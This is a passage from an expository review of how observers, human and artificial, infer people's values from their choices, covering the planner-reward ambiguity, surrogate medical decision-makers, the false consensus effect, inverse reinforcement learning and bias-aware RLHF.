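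Choices can also leave beliefs ambiguous, even when the chooser is perfectly rational. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, imagine a medical AI that picks whichever of two treatments it expects to work better. They construct two sets of beliefs about underlying causes that fit the data from all its past patients equally well. Doctors then start giving patients another drug that fixes their blood pressure. Under one set of beliefs, the AI now expects the first treatment to work 20% of the time and the second 80%. Under the other, it expects 80% and 40%. An observer who has seen only the earlier patients can't predict which treatment it will choose.

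### Planners and rewards

The third kind of unidentifiability appears when the observer does not know how rational the person is. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by two things, a reward function R and a planner p, which is the rule that turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. Their behaviour is a policy π, which specifies what they do in every situation, so

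p(R) = π

The observer knows the policy π and has to work out p and R. Armstrong and Mindermann make this as easy as possible by assuming that the observer knows the complete policy and how the world works. Further watching would add nothing, since the observer can already predict every action.

Their first theorem shows that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The one-line proof uses a planner that turns every reward function into that policy. A colleague who always takes apples might love pears but have a planner that makes her take apples whatever she wants. Her behaviour therefore doesn't rule out any reward function.

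Observing choices in new environments helped with shaping, but new environments don't by themselves separate values from rationality. Observing a commuter before and after the city builds the tunnel is informative only if the observer assumes that she plans in the same known way both times. An observer who assumes nothing about how she plans can attribute whatever she does in the new setting to her planning as well.

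Because of this ambiguity, a helper who acts on the inferred values can leave the person worse off. Suppose a helper can hand the colleague an apple or a pear, one of which is worth 1 to her and the other −1. A wrong guess leaves her 2 worse off than the right one. A helper who can't tell which is which can do no better than toss a coin, which leaves her 1 worse off on average. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a general version of this result, which Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017. Whatever the helper does, there is some reward function under which the shortfall from the best outcome is at least half the largest possible shortfall.

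The same gap appears when an observer uses Bayes' rule to infer someone's values. To calculate how probable the person's choices are under a given set of values, the observer has to average over the planners the person might have, weighted by how likely each planner is. Without those weights, the observer can't calculate the likelihood that Bayes' rule requires.

### Why simplicity does not help

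The theorem is unsurprising, as Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge, because it allows any planner, however bizarre. Scientists face a similar problem whenever many theories fit the same data, and they usually respond with Occam's razor, choosing the simplest one. The paper's main result is that Occam's razor does not rule out a planner that ignores all rewards, even though such a planner sounds contrived.

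To measure simplicity, they use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. They then consider these pairs, all of which reproduce the person's behaviour exactly:

| Planner | Reward function | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Produces her behaviour whatever the rewards | 0 for everything | She wants nothing |
| Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does in each situation, 0 for anything else | She wants to do exactly what she does, and never errs |
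| Always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She always does what she likes least |
| Her true planner, made to work on reversed rewards | Her true rewards, reversed | She wants the opposite of what she really wants, and pursues the opposite of that |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the first three pairs degenerate. They argue that these are among the simplest pairs that fit the person's behaviour. Running the planner from any pair that fits on its reward function gives that behaviour, and a few more instructions turn the behaviour into a degenerate pair. If the simplest pair that fits takes 10,000 lines of code and these extra steps take 20, each degenerate pair needs at most 10,020 lines. No pair that fits can be much simpler than these three, so a preference for simplicity can't exclude them.

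The last pair is more troubling because it would remain even if the observer found some other way to rule out the first three. It adds a minus sign to the rewards and another inside the planner, and the two cancel. The reversed description is only slightly longer or shorter than the true one, however long that is. This extends the third row of the fruit table to planners of any kind.

They also argue that a sensible account of a real person is much more complex than the degenerate pairs, so Occam's razor would count against it. Such an account must specify the size of each bias in each situation. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods shifted with the last digits of their social security numbers, and the shift was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to include that difference and many others like it. They argue this informally and state it as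 a conjecture. The reversed pair does not depend on the conjecture, and if it were false, simplicity would still not distinguish the true account from the degenerate ones.

### How much depends on the programming language

The result depends on the programming language, because program length does. A programmer could invent a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the true planner and rewards, and every other planner-reward pair takes millions of lines. Switching languages changes program lengths by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which simple steps such as running a planner or reversing a sign need only short programs. They note that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable in general.

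This is a gap in the formal argument, but it helps little in practice. To exclude the reversed pair, the language would have to make a minus sign long to write in one description of the person and short in the other. It is hard to see why anyone would choose such a language without already knowing which description was true.

Other measures of simplicity don't solve the problem either. Counting running time would penalise the second pair, which checks what the person would do once for every available action, but a modified planner can skip the repeated checks. The first pair is no slower than the behaviour itself. Penalising only complicated rewards doesn't exclude the first pair, and penalising only complicated planners doesn't exclude the second or third. Requiring the planner and the rewards to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but an observer could then use one pair in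 some situations and another in the rest.

### Adding assumptions or evidence

The most common reply is to restrict which planners the observer considers. Assuming noisy rationality with a positive β rules out both the planner that ignores rewards and the reversed pair. The restriction can be looser. Evans and colleagues allowed for both temptation and false beliefs, and their agents' routes could still favour one explanation over another. Choices can therefore help select a planner from a limited set, but they cannot show that the set contains the right one, because a planner outside it might fit equally well.

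An observer may also know how someone behaves in certain situations. Suppose a woman takes £2 over £1 on 88% of trials and an apple over a pear on 73%. Her choices alone don't establish that more money is better for her, or that she is as reliable with fruit as with money. If the observer assumes both, the first result gives a reliability (β) of 2 per pound, and the second makes an apple worth 50p more to her than a pear.

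Economists have used the same method to infer beliefs. Professional tennis players presumably want to win, so researchers can treat the reward as known and estimate players' beliefs about their chances from the direction of their serves. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes this work and notes that it also needs restrictions on the form those beliefs can take.

Asking people what they want usually works in daily life, but it doesn't remove the ambiguity, because an answer is also behaviour. A complete policy already includes what someone would say to any question, and treating the answer as sincere and well informed is a further assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's accounts of their own values change with something as trivial as the order of the questions. They also cite an experiment by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which people disagreed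 about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles. Some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side, so asking them at different times would have given different accounts of their rationality.

One could instead examine how the person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens, and he has been betting confidently. She calls his bet. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens. Her call fits both explanations, even though her rewards in the two cases are exact opposites. Examining her reasoning would show whether she estimated her chance of winning from the cards or from Bob's manner.

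That works only if the observer knows which part of the procedure represents what. Brain imaging has a similar problem. Researchers interpret vmPFC activity as value largely because it tracks numbers from a model that they fitted to choices by assuming that people tend to choose what they value. The vmPFC also responds when people win money, but interpreting that response as value assumes that they want the money.

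Inferring values from choices also requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about which rewards a person is likely to have or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation alone cannot supply them. They can be very modest, such as "people generally prefer less pain to more". Their effect is clearest when someone else has influenced the behaviour. Suppose a manipulative advert leads people to buy a product. Their purchases are consistent both with their now wanting it and buying rationally, and with their wants being unchanged and the advert having overridden their judgement. A seller who looks only at sales will conclude that the customers like the product.

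### When a bias looks like a different world

An observer can learn more about someone by changing what happens to them than by only watching, provided the observer assumes enough about how the person learns. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a simulated user who chooses repeatedly among options that either succeed or fail. Each round, the user draws a random guess about each option's success rate from their current beliefs and picks the option with the highest guess. An observer, such as an AI system trying to learn what the user prefers, sees the choices but not the results.

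Some users have a static bias, which means that they misperceive outcomes at fixed rates. In one example, the user sees 75% of real successes as successes, and also sees 15% of failures as successes. An option that really succeeds 60% of the time then seems to succeed at a rate of

(0.75 × 0.60) + (0.15 × 0.40) = 0.51

An unbiased user in a world where that option succeeds 51% of the time would have the same experiences, form the same beliefs and make the same choices as the biased user. Biechy and colleagues prove that the two users produce every sequence of choices with exactly the same probability, so no method that looks only at choices can tell them apart better than chance, no matter how many choices it observes. In simulations with six settings, a trained classifier was right between 49.5% and 50.3% of the time.

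The bias can even reverse what the user seems to prefer. In one of the six settings, the user saw 30% of successes and 80% of failures as successes. To this user, an option that succeeds 60% of the time seems to succeed 50% of the time, and one that succeeds 20% seems to succeed 70%. The user comes to favour the worse option, so an observer would conclude that it was the better one.

Confirmation bias works differently, because it depends on what the user already believes. In the model, the user always notices successes but tends to mistake failures for successes, especially when confident in the option, and so can get stuck. Over 1,000 rounds, the gap between users' results and those from always choosing the best option was 17 times as large for biased users as for unbiased ones. Biechy and colleagues have not determined whether choices alone could reveal this bias.

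In simulations, an observer could distinguish an unbiased user from one who mistakes every failure for a success by forcing an option to fail several times in a row. Suppose the user starts out thinking that the option succeeds about 83% of the time, with the confidence of someone who has seen only a few results. After 16 forced failures, an unbiased user's estimate drops to about 23%, and they switch to another option. A user who mistakes every failure for a success raises their estimate to about 95% and stays with the option. When the observer could also dictate the user's choices, 16 rounds were enough to separate the two kinds of user almost completely. This took 27 rounds when the observer could only make the option fail if the user happened to pick it.

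Forced failures may not reveal a static bias. A user who always recognises failures but sometimes misses successes sees forced failures just as an unbiased user does, so the two remain indistinguishable. If the user sometimes mistakes failures for successes, an intervention could in principle distinguish them from an unbiased user, but Biechy and colleagues have not worked out which interventions would do so reliably.

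All of this evidence comes from mathematics and simulation, with no human participants. Biechy and colleagues acknowledge that forcing 16 failures in a row on real users would badly frustrate them, damage their trust or drive them away. They call for a strict ban on fabricated outcomes, and say that safe tests must rely on consent, low stakes and counter-evidence that people can verify. The method also assumes that the user wants successes and learns in a particular way. A diner who returns to a restaurant after a run of bad meals may be ignoring the evidence about the food, or may go there for the view. Forced failures would produce the same behaviour in both cases, so the observer would already have to know why the diner goes there.

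## Do human observers escape this problem?

The ambiguity between planners and rewards affects people as much as computers. Yet when a colleague takes an apple every day, hardly anyone wonders whether she loves pears and reliably pursues the opposite of what she loves. Observers dismiss that explanation without noticing because they already know a lot about people.

### Knowledge from one's own case

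Human observers have much the same bodies and drives as the people they watch, so they expect others to seek food and avoid injury. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) writes that he is highly confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, does not want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight. He infers this from more basic things he assumes the cousin values, such as health.

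De Font-Reaulx argues that people want many things because they expect those things to lead to something else they want, which lets an observer infer wants that a person has never acted on. His example is Miriam, who wants a flu vaccination because she wants to avoid flu. If having flu is worth −10 to her, and she believes that the vaccine cuts her risk from 20% to 8%, then vaccination is worth (0.20 − 0.08) × 10 = 1.2 to her. If she thinks the vaccine does nothing, vaccination is worth 0. The calculation assumes that Miriam's wants follow sensibly from her beliefs and her other wants, so it relies on a prior about her planner as well as her rewards.

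People also know the usual mistakes from experience. Someone who has stopped for a doughnut on the way to a salad can recognise temptation in others. She also doesn't have to infer her own wants from her choices alone. If she picks up the apple by accident, she can feel that she wanted the pear. She therefore seems to know both the reward and the planner in her own case, and she can use that case as a model for other people.

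However, people know their own planners less well than they may think. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research on the "bias blind spot", people's tendency to overlook their own biases. They also note that psychologists discovered many biases only recently, which would be surprising if people could find them by looking inward.

Speech and emotion also help. Someone who bites into an apple, grimaces and says "I meant to take the pear" almost certainly took the apple by mistake. Some planner could still make a person who loves apples behave this way, but an observer who herself grimaces at food she dislikes will think such a planner very unlikely. Speech and emotion can then help her choose among the explanations she takes seriously, such as a slip, a habit or a change of taste.

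### Agreement and accuracy

Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people routinely judge what others want and how irrational they are, and that different people's judgments often match. Since neither behaviour nor simplicity can single out one account of a person's values and irrationality, they conclude that people must share normative assumptions. They say people do not learn these assumptions from observation.

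It is hard to explain why the judgments match without such assumptions, but people may learn some of them. A child who assumes that people tend to get what they like can learn by watching that tastes differ or that her uncle is forgetful. Only that first assumption has to come from somewhere else, possibly evolution.

Evolution would not necessarily have given people the right assumption. A reversed planner with reversed rewards predicts the same choices as the true pair, so natural selection for predicting others would not favour either pair. Selection for helping others might favour the true pair, because a parent who misjudges what a child needs could lose the child. But natural selection favours survival and reproduction, which Armstrong and Mindermann note are not the same as human goals.

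Observers can agree about what someone values and all be wrong. Suppose a new employee never comes to the office parties, and everyone concludes that she dislikes parties. In fact she would love to come but is too shy to walk in alone. Her colleagues agree because they all assume that people go to events they would enjoy. Armstrong and Mindermann make a similar point about economists who read preferences directly from choices: someone who fails to achieve a goal they could have achieved did not necessarily want to fail.

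A strong prior also doesn't make the evidence more informative. Suppose an observer believes that 90% of people pursue what they like and that 10% reliably end up with what they like less. He starts with no idea whether a colleague prefers apples or pears. When she takes an apple, he becomes 90% sure that she prefers apples. After a hundred apples he is still 90% sure, because both kinds of people would produce that record. An observer who thinks the two kinds are equally common stays at 50%. If the first observer is right, it is because of his starting belief, and seeing her take more apples would never bring the two observers' estimates closer.

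The shared assumptions also vary between cultures. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Joan Miller, who found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Miller attributed this to different cultural ideas of what a person is, rather than to differences in ability or information. A prior that came entirely from having a human body would not vary like this.

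### Relatives who speak for patients

To measure how accurately people infer what someone else wants, researchers need an independent record of what that person wants. Medicine provides one of the best tests. When patients can no longer make decisions, doctors often ask a relative or another surrogate to choose as the patient would have. Most surrogates have known the patient for years and can draw on what the patient has said, so they should be among the people best able to judge.

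Researchers give patients and their surrogates the same imagined medical scenarios separately, then compare the patients' answers with the surrogates' predictions. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), Shalowitz and colleagues pooled 16 such studies with 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs. Surrogates were right 68% of the time, and they did no better when the patient had chosen them or had discussed treatment wishes with them. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* reports that more than 90% of the scenarios concerned treatment needed to save or sustain life.

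Newer figures are similar. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024) reviewed research on surrogates and dementia and found a median accuracy of 71%, with a range of 33% to 100%. It is less negative about whether talking helps, and includes a 1998 study of 300 pairs in which the odds of a correct prediction were 1.9 times as high when the patient had discussed end-of-life care with the surrogate in detail. Other studies in the review found no such benefit, so conversation seems to help some surrogates but not reliably.

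These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how often a simple guess would be right. A study of imagined strokes, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios*, reported that surrogates in 200 pairs were right 76.5% of the time. Patients and surrogates considered four choices, each between a clot-dissolving drug and an alternative. The table compares the surrogates with a guesser who always gives the patients' most common answer. The figures come from the study's counts, except that the last row also uses the overall average:

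| Alternative to the drug | Surrogates right | Guesser right |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 96% | 97.5% |
| A procedure to remove the clot | 87% | 90.5% |
| A standard clinical trial | 74% | 78.5% |
| A trial that adapts as results come in | 49% | 58% |

The guesser does better every time. The study also reported kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, and here it ranged from −0.02 to 0.18. Surrogates therefore knew roughly what patients in general want, but almost nothing about how their own patient differed from other patients.

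*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* goes further and claims that surrogates in general are no more reliable than chance. The stroke results fit that claim, but the pooled 68% accuracy neither supports nor refutes it, because the accuracy expected by chance depends on how many patients want the same thing.

*I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) compared what 667 people over 50 in Switzerland believed about their partners' end-of-life wishes with what the partners said. About 95% of the sample wanted to forgo life-prolonging treatment if they lost capacity and had little hope of regaining it. Only 81% correctly identified their partner's view on this, 8% were wrong, and most of the rest said they had no idea.

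Participants also rated how much their partner valued 11 aspects of dying, such as being free of pain or choosing where to die. On a four-point scale, they matched the partner's exact answer for an average of 5.1 aspects and correctly judged whether the aspect was important to the partner for 8.6. Choosing where to die was the hardest to judge, with 42% of participants wrong about whether it was important to their partner.

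More than 80% of participants thought they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well. Confidence was only weakly related to accuracy, as those who said "very well" matched just 0.66 more answers out of 11 than those who said they knew little.

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) tested whether knowing someone personally adds much when predicting their wishes. It used data on 1,811 people from the same Swiss survey to predict who would want resuscitation if their heart or breathing stopped. Three models, including one that used only demographic data, did better than the participants' partners. The best was right 70.6% of the time. That is modest, because 63% of Meier and colleagues' participants wanted resuscitation, so always guessing "yes" would be right about 63% of the time.

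Some errors may not be the observer's fault. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their own wishes unpredictably. Surrogates may also understand a wish differently from the patient. In one small experiment in Clayton and colleagues' review, all the surrogates who saw a video of a patient with advanced dementia predicted correctly, compared with a third of those who only heard a description. The experiment had only 14 pairs, so it is weak evidence that people need to picture the same situation to predict each other.

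Researchers can't check these predictions in the cases that matter most. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* that an incapacitated patient cannot confirm a prediction, and one who recovers may no longer want what they would have wanted before. Tests with imagined scenarios are the best available substitute.

These tests are also easier than separating values from rationality, because a surrogate only has to predict an answer. An observer with the wrong account of someone's values could still predict every answer correctly, so high scores would not have shown that people solve the harder problem. Even close relatives often predict wrongly.

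### Partners and their tastes

Partners also make many mistakes about each other's everyday tastes. In *Older but Not Wiser*, Scheibehenne, Mata and Todd (2011) asked couples to predict each other's ratings of foods, films and kitchen designs on a four-point scale. Young couples, together for about two years, were right roughly 42% of the time, and older couples, together for about forty years, roughly 37%. Random guessing would give 25%. The older couples may have done worse because they relied on out-of-date knowledge or paid less attention.

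Knowing someone well can also make it harder to learn more about them. Lerouge and Warlop (2006), in *Why It Is So Hard to Predict Our Partner's Product Preferences*, found that people learned less from feedback about their partner's opinions of products than from feedback about a stranger's. Participants seemed to rely on what they already believed about their partner.

### Assuming that others are like oneself

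As in the snack experiment, people who lack information about someone often use their own preferences to guess that person's. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, asked 153 people in romantic relationships to make end-of-life decisions for themselves and to predict their partner's. Participants predicted that their partner would decide much as they would.

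Psychologists call a general form of this tendency the false consensus effect, a term from Ross, Greene and House (1977). They asked students to walk around a campus wearing a large advertising board, then to estimate how many others would agree to do it. Students who agreed thought about 62% of others would, while those who refused thought only about 33% would, so at least one group's estimate was wrong.

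The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in 1989 that the gap need not be irrational, because a person's own answer is evidence about what people do. Suppose a student considers every percentage of people willing to wear the board equally likely. Under Bayes' rule, one "yes" raises her best estimate from 50% to 67%, and one "no" lowers it to 33%. If she knows only her own answer, her estimate should be close to those the students gave. Stephen Hoch reported in 1987 that many people would have predicted others more accurately if they had relied more on their own views.

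This defence works only while a person has little other evidence. If the student learns that 20 randomly chosen people all agreed, her own answer should barely change her estimate, which should be 96% if she would agree herself and 91% if she would refuse. Krueger and Clement (1994) tested such a case and found that people still gave their own answer too much weight, even after being taught about the bias.

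The defence also depends on the other person coming from the same group as the observer. A student's willingness to wear the board is reasonable evidence about other students on her campus, but poor evidence about their grandparents. Someone who uses her own mind as a guide to others' values and errors can be misled in the same way, and the risk is greatest with people whose lives, cultures or minds differ most from hers.

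### An experiment that would pose the problem

Brain-imaging studies cannot yet show how people deal with the ambiguity, because participants in the standard tasks never have to resolve it. The agent they observe is usually an algorithm that chooses by a softmax rule with a fixed, positive β, so by design it tends to pursue what it values. Researchers make the same assumption in the models they fit to participants. Even in Nicolle and colleagues' experiment, which used real partners, participants only had to reproduce the partner's choices.

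An experiment on this problem would need people who make the same choices but value different things, and a task in which the difference matters. For example, each demonstrator could use a machine with two levers, marked blue and orange, that drop tokens into a closed box. The researchers would pay half the demonstrators for blue tokens and half for orange ones. They would also swap the labels on some machines without telling the demonstrators. A demonstrator who wants orange tokens but has a mislabeled machine would then fill the box with blue ones, as would a demonstrator who wants blue and has a correctly labeled machine.

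Participants would see only the tokens dropping into the box. They would then hand each demonstrator one token, and earn money if it was the colour that the demonstrator wanted. If the researchers told participants that one machine in ten was faulty, a blue token should make them 90% sure that the demonstrator wanted blue, and more blue tokens should not increase their confidence. If nine in ten were faulty, they should hand over an orange token. If the researchers gave no figure, participants' choices would show what they assumed about other people's mistakes.

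In other versions, researchers could add one kind of evidence at a time, such as the demonstrator's expression when they open the box or their answer to a single question, and measure how much each helps. They could also replace the faulty machine with a human failing such as temptation, and recruit demonstrators from a different culture to test whether participants' assumptions still worked.

The researchers could use a scanner to compare a participant's brain activity for two demonstrators who had produced the same tokens but who the participant believed wanted different colours. Activity that represents inferred values should differ between the two demonstrators, while activity that only tracks the most frequent colour should not. This design still relies on the normative assumption that the demonstrators want the money, because otherwise the researchers would not know what the demonstrators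 want.

### Is there a fact about what someone values?

In that experiment, the researchers decide what the right answer is. Philosophers disagree about whether there is always a right answer in ordinary life. De Font-Reaulx takes values to be psychological facts. On his account, how much someone values an outcome is how they would judge it if they encountered it, even if they have never thought about it. He cites neuroscientific evidence that the brain computes expected value, but he starts from the assumption that such facts exist and does not argue for it at length.

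The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in *The Intentional Stance* (1987) that to have beliefs and desires is to be a system whose behaviour others can reliably predict by treating it as a rational agent. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he accepted that two conflicting interpretations of a person could predict that person's behaviour about equally well, with no deeper fact to decide between them.

Dennett's view seems to remove the worst of the ambiguity. Interpreters begin by assuming that a person is mostly rational, so they don't seriously consider that the colleague "really" loves the fruit she never takes. On this view, the normative assumption is part of what it means to want something. But the view helps less with a man who smokes every day and says he wishes he didn't. One observer may say that he wants to quit and is weak, and another that he wants to smoke and is embarrassed about it.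 If both predict his behavior equally well, Dennett would say that neither has missed any fact about what he wants.

On de Font-Reaulx's view, one of the observers could be wrong, and evidence about how the smoker reaches his decisions might show which. But his definition depends on how someone "would judge" an outcome, and there may be several answers to that, since the order of the questions can change what people say they value. De Font-Reaulx also raises the case of a person who values smoking only because he wrongly believes it is nearly harmless, and leaves open whether a helper should follow what the person wants now or what he would want if he knew the truth.

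## How does human inference compare with the methods used in AI?

Engineers who want an AI system to help the smoker also have to decide which of his actions count as mistakes. In the two standard methods, they mostly decide this when they choose a formula that links rewards to choices, before the system has any behaviour to learn from.

### Fitting rewards to demonstrations

Maximum-entropy inverse RL describes a course of action with numbers called features, such as the minutes it takes or the number of parks it passes. It assumes the reward is a weighted sum of these features, and finds the weights by looking for a policy whose average features match the demonstrator's. Gleave and Toyer (2022) explain in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that if the true reward is a weighted sum of those features, a policy that matches them earns as much reward as the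 demonstrator does, whatever the true weights are.

Suppose a woman walks home by one of three routes, which pass no parks, one park and two parks. Over many days she passes 1.4 parks on average. Several habits would give that figure. She could take the one-park route 60% of the time and the two-park route 40%, or she could never take the one-park route and take the two-park route 70% of the time. The method settles on the most evenly spread probabilities that still average 1.4, which *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) describes as the least biased explanation of the data. Those probabilities always take the form

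probability of a route = e^(weight × parks on that route) / sum of the same term over all routes

This is the softmax with β fixed at 1. The system then finds the weight by trial and correction:

1. It starts with a weight of 0, which gives every route a one-in-three chance and an average of 1 park.
2. It compares that average with the woman's 1.4 and finds a gap of 0.4.
3. It raises the weight by the gap, to 0.4. The predicted average is now 1.26.
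4. It repeats the comparison until the gap closes, at a weight of 0.64. The routes then have probabilities of 15%, 29% and 55%.

*Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games and GNEP Framework* (2024) notes that the same weights also maximise the probability of the demonstrator's recorded behaviour.

When actions have consequences later on, the system also needs to look ahead. *Interaction-limited Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the equations, which amount to

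value of an action = reward now + γ × average value of the states it could lead to

value of a state = ln(sum of e^(value of action) over the available actions)

probability of an action = e^(value of the action − value of the state)

The system solves these again each time it changes the weights. In the current version of the method, "causal" means that each action may depend only on what has already happened. According to *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), Brian Ziebart introduced this version in 2010 to correct his earlier method, which could treat choices as if they depended on future events. For example, the earlier method could treat a driver who met only green lights as having chosen them. Later versions replace the weighted sum with a deep neural network, as *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes.

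The softmax here follows from the mathematics, not from a claim about psychology, but it still leads the system to treat what the woman does often as what she likes. Suppose she dislikes parks, with a reward of −1 for each, but passes them out of habit. A system that copies her averages gets a reward of −1.4 by her standards, the same as she does. A system that maximises the inferred reward takes the two-park route every day and gets −2. So a wrong reward does little harm while a system only imitates someone in familiar surroundings, but it does more harm once the system tries to improve on what they do.

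### Learning from comparisons

Developers of language models usually learn rewards from comparisons instead, as part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators say which of two responses they prefer, a reward model learns to score each response, and developers then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual formula, which is the softmax from the apple and pear example with the scores of responses A and B replacing the values of the fruit. Developers typically fix β at one value for all annotators and questions, often 1.

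If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2, the formula predicts that an annotator will prefer A 73% of the time. When she does, training widens the gap between the scores in proportion to 1 − 0.73 = 0.27. When she prefers B, training narrows it in proportion to 0.73. These corrections are the actual choice minus the probability the model gave to it, which is how Suzuki and colleagues defined the sAPE. The gap between the parks the woman passes and the parks the model predicts is an error of the same kind. People and these AI methods may therefore learn from choices by similar arithmetic, but they bring different assumptions to it:

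| | Human observer | Maximum-entropy inverse RL | Learning from comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | Own body and tastes, and years of knowing people | The features the designers chose, then the most evenly spread explanation | Whatever the reward model learned from text beforehand |
| Evidence used | Choices, rejected options, effort, speed, speech and facial expressions | Recorded states and actions, and usually a model of how actions change the world | Which of two responses an annotator preferred |
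| Model of error | Mostly rational, with allowances for ignorance and temptation | Random, with one fixed β | Random, usually with the same β for everyone |
| Amount of data | Sometimes a handful of choices | Often thousands of demonstrations | Often thousands of comparisons; the larger dataset that Horter and colleagues used has about 29,000 cases |
| What happens to the inferred values | The observer represents them and mostly keeps her own, though these can shift | The system usually adopts them as its goal | Training makes the language model favour high-scoring responses |

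The difference in how much data people and AI systems need is smaller than it looks. A child who infers what someone likes from five toys has already watched people for years, and a reward model that starts from a language model has already been trained on a large amount of text.

The last row matters more. If a jazz lover misjudges her friend's taste in opera, she buys one bad record, but her own tastes and aims stay the same. A system that adopts an inferred reward applies any mistake in it to everything it does afterwards.

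### Learning the biases instead of assuming them

An engineer who doubts that human errors are random could try to learn how people plan from data, along with their rewards. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. Their example is a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. An engineer who assumes noisy rationality cannot tell whether the student underestimated the work or wanted to finish late.

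The unidentifiability result rules out learning the planner with no assumptions, so Shah and colleagues assumed that a demonstrator plans in the same way across similar tasks. They then added one of two further assumptions: that the system knows the rewards in some tasks, or that the demonstrator is close to optimal. Twelve simulated demonstrators moved around small grids with rewarding and penalised squares. Some gave in to temptation, some saw only nearby rewards, some misjudged risks, and half also chose with random noise. A neural network stood in for the planner. The researchers scored each method by how much of the best possible reward an agent would get if it planned with the rewards the method had inferred:

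| How the method obtained its planner | Average share of the best possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed an optimal demonstrator | 67.0% |
| Assumed noisy rationality | 79.7% |
| Learned it from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Started near optimal, then learned it together with the rewards | 86.4% |
| Learned it together with the rewards, with no such start | 2.6% |

The last row comes close to demonstrating the ambiguity experimentally. The method with no starting assumption predicted more of the optimal demonstrator's actions on new grids (72%) than the method that started near optimal (64%), but it recovered almost nothing about what the demonstrator wanted.

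Shah and colleagues judged their results to be mixed, because the neural network planned poorly. With an exact planner in its place, the inferred rewards for the optimal demonstrator were worth 98% of the maximum, against about 87% with the network. They concluded that this loss outweighed the gain from learning biases. Yet the exact planner averaged only 72% over all twelve demonstrators because it did very badly with some of the noisy ones, so exact planning is not much of an advantage when the model of the demonstrator is wrong.

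### Modelling particular biases

Later work has mostly assumed a specific kind of error and estimated its size. Banerjee and colleagues, who modelled drivers with limited attention, also tested how well standard inverse RL explains such a driver. They simulated 100 trips by a driver who tended to overlook ice, then fitted an inverse RL model that could explain the trips by a liking for ice, random choices or impatience. The fitted driver was more erratic than the original and sometimes never reached the goal. It mostly drove over the first of two ice patches, while the original had driven over both about equally often. A model with a separate reward for every action in every place could have fitted better, but it would only have redescribed what the driver did.

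Banerjee and colleagues then used ten real road scenes from a dataset released by the self-driving company Waymo. They simulated 215 drivers with different habits of attention and reliably recovered those habits from 80 short trips (12 minutes of driving) per driver. However, the method was given the drivers' goals and had to infer only their attention. Because the drivers were simulated, the experiment also doesn't show whether the method would work on real people.

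Horter and colleagues address biased annotators, using the "Linda problem" as an example. People read about an outspoken philosophy graduate, and most judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible. If three in four annotators make this mistake, the usual formula scores the wrong response higher by ln 3, or about 1.1. Training a language model to produce higher-scoring responses then pushes it towards the wrong response every time, so the one annotator in four who was right has no influence on the result.

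Their remedy is to give each comparison its own β:

β = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × (θ − D)))

Here D is another language model's estimate of the probability that the annotator's choice reflects a bias. The researchers tune the threshold θ and the steepness k on separate data. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, β is about 0.02 for a choice with D = 0.9 and about 0.98 for one with D = 0.1. If the reward model starts with equal scores, three biased choices together shift the scores by 3 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.03, and one sound choice shifts them the other way by 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.49.

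The simulated annotators preferred the biased answer three times out of four. On the larger dataset, a language model gave the unbiased answer 42.4% of the time before any training, about 2% after training with a fixed β, and 67.6% after training with a varying β. The improvement over the fixed β depended on how well the judge detected the bias. It exceeded 80 percentage points for the 21 types of bias that the judge detected with more than 85% accuracy, and was almost zero for the four that it detected less than 55% of the time.

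A β near 0 makes the system ignore a choice, whereas a human observer can still get information from it. For example, someone who sees Alice stop for a doughnut on her way to the café can learn that she prefers the café. The method also requires each question to have a right answer, as every question in these datasets did.

### Language models as a source of hypotheses

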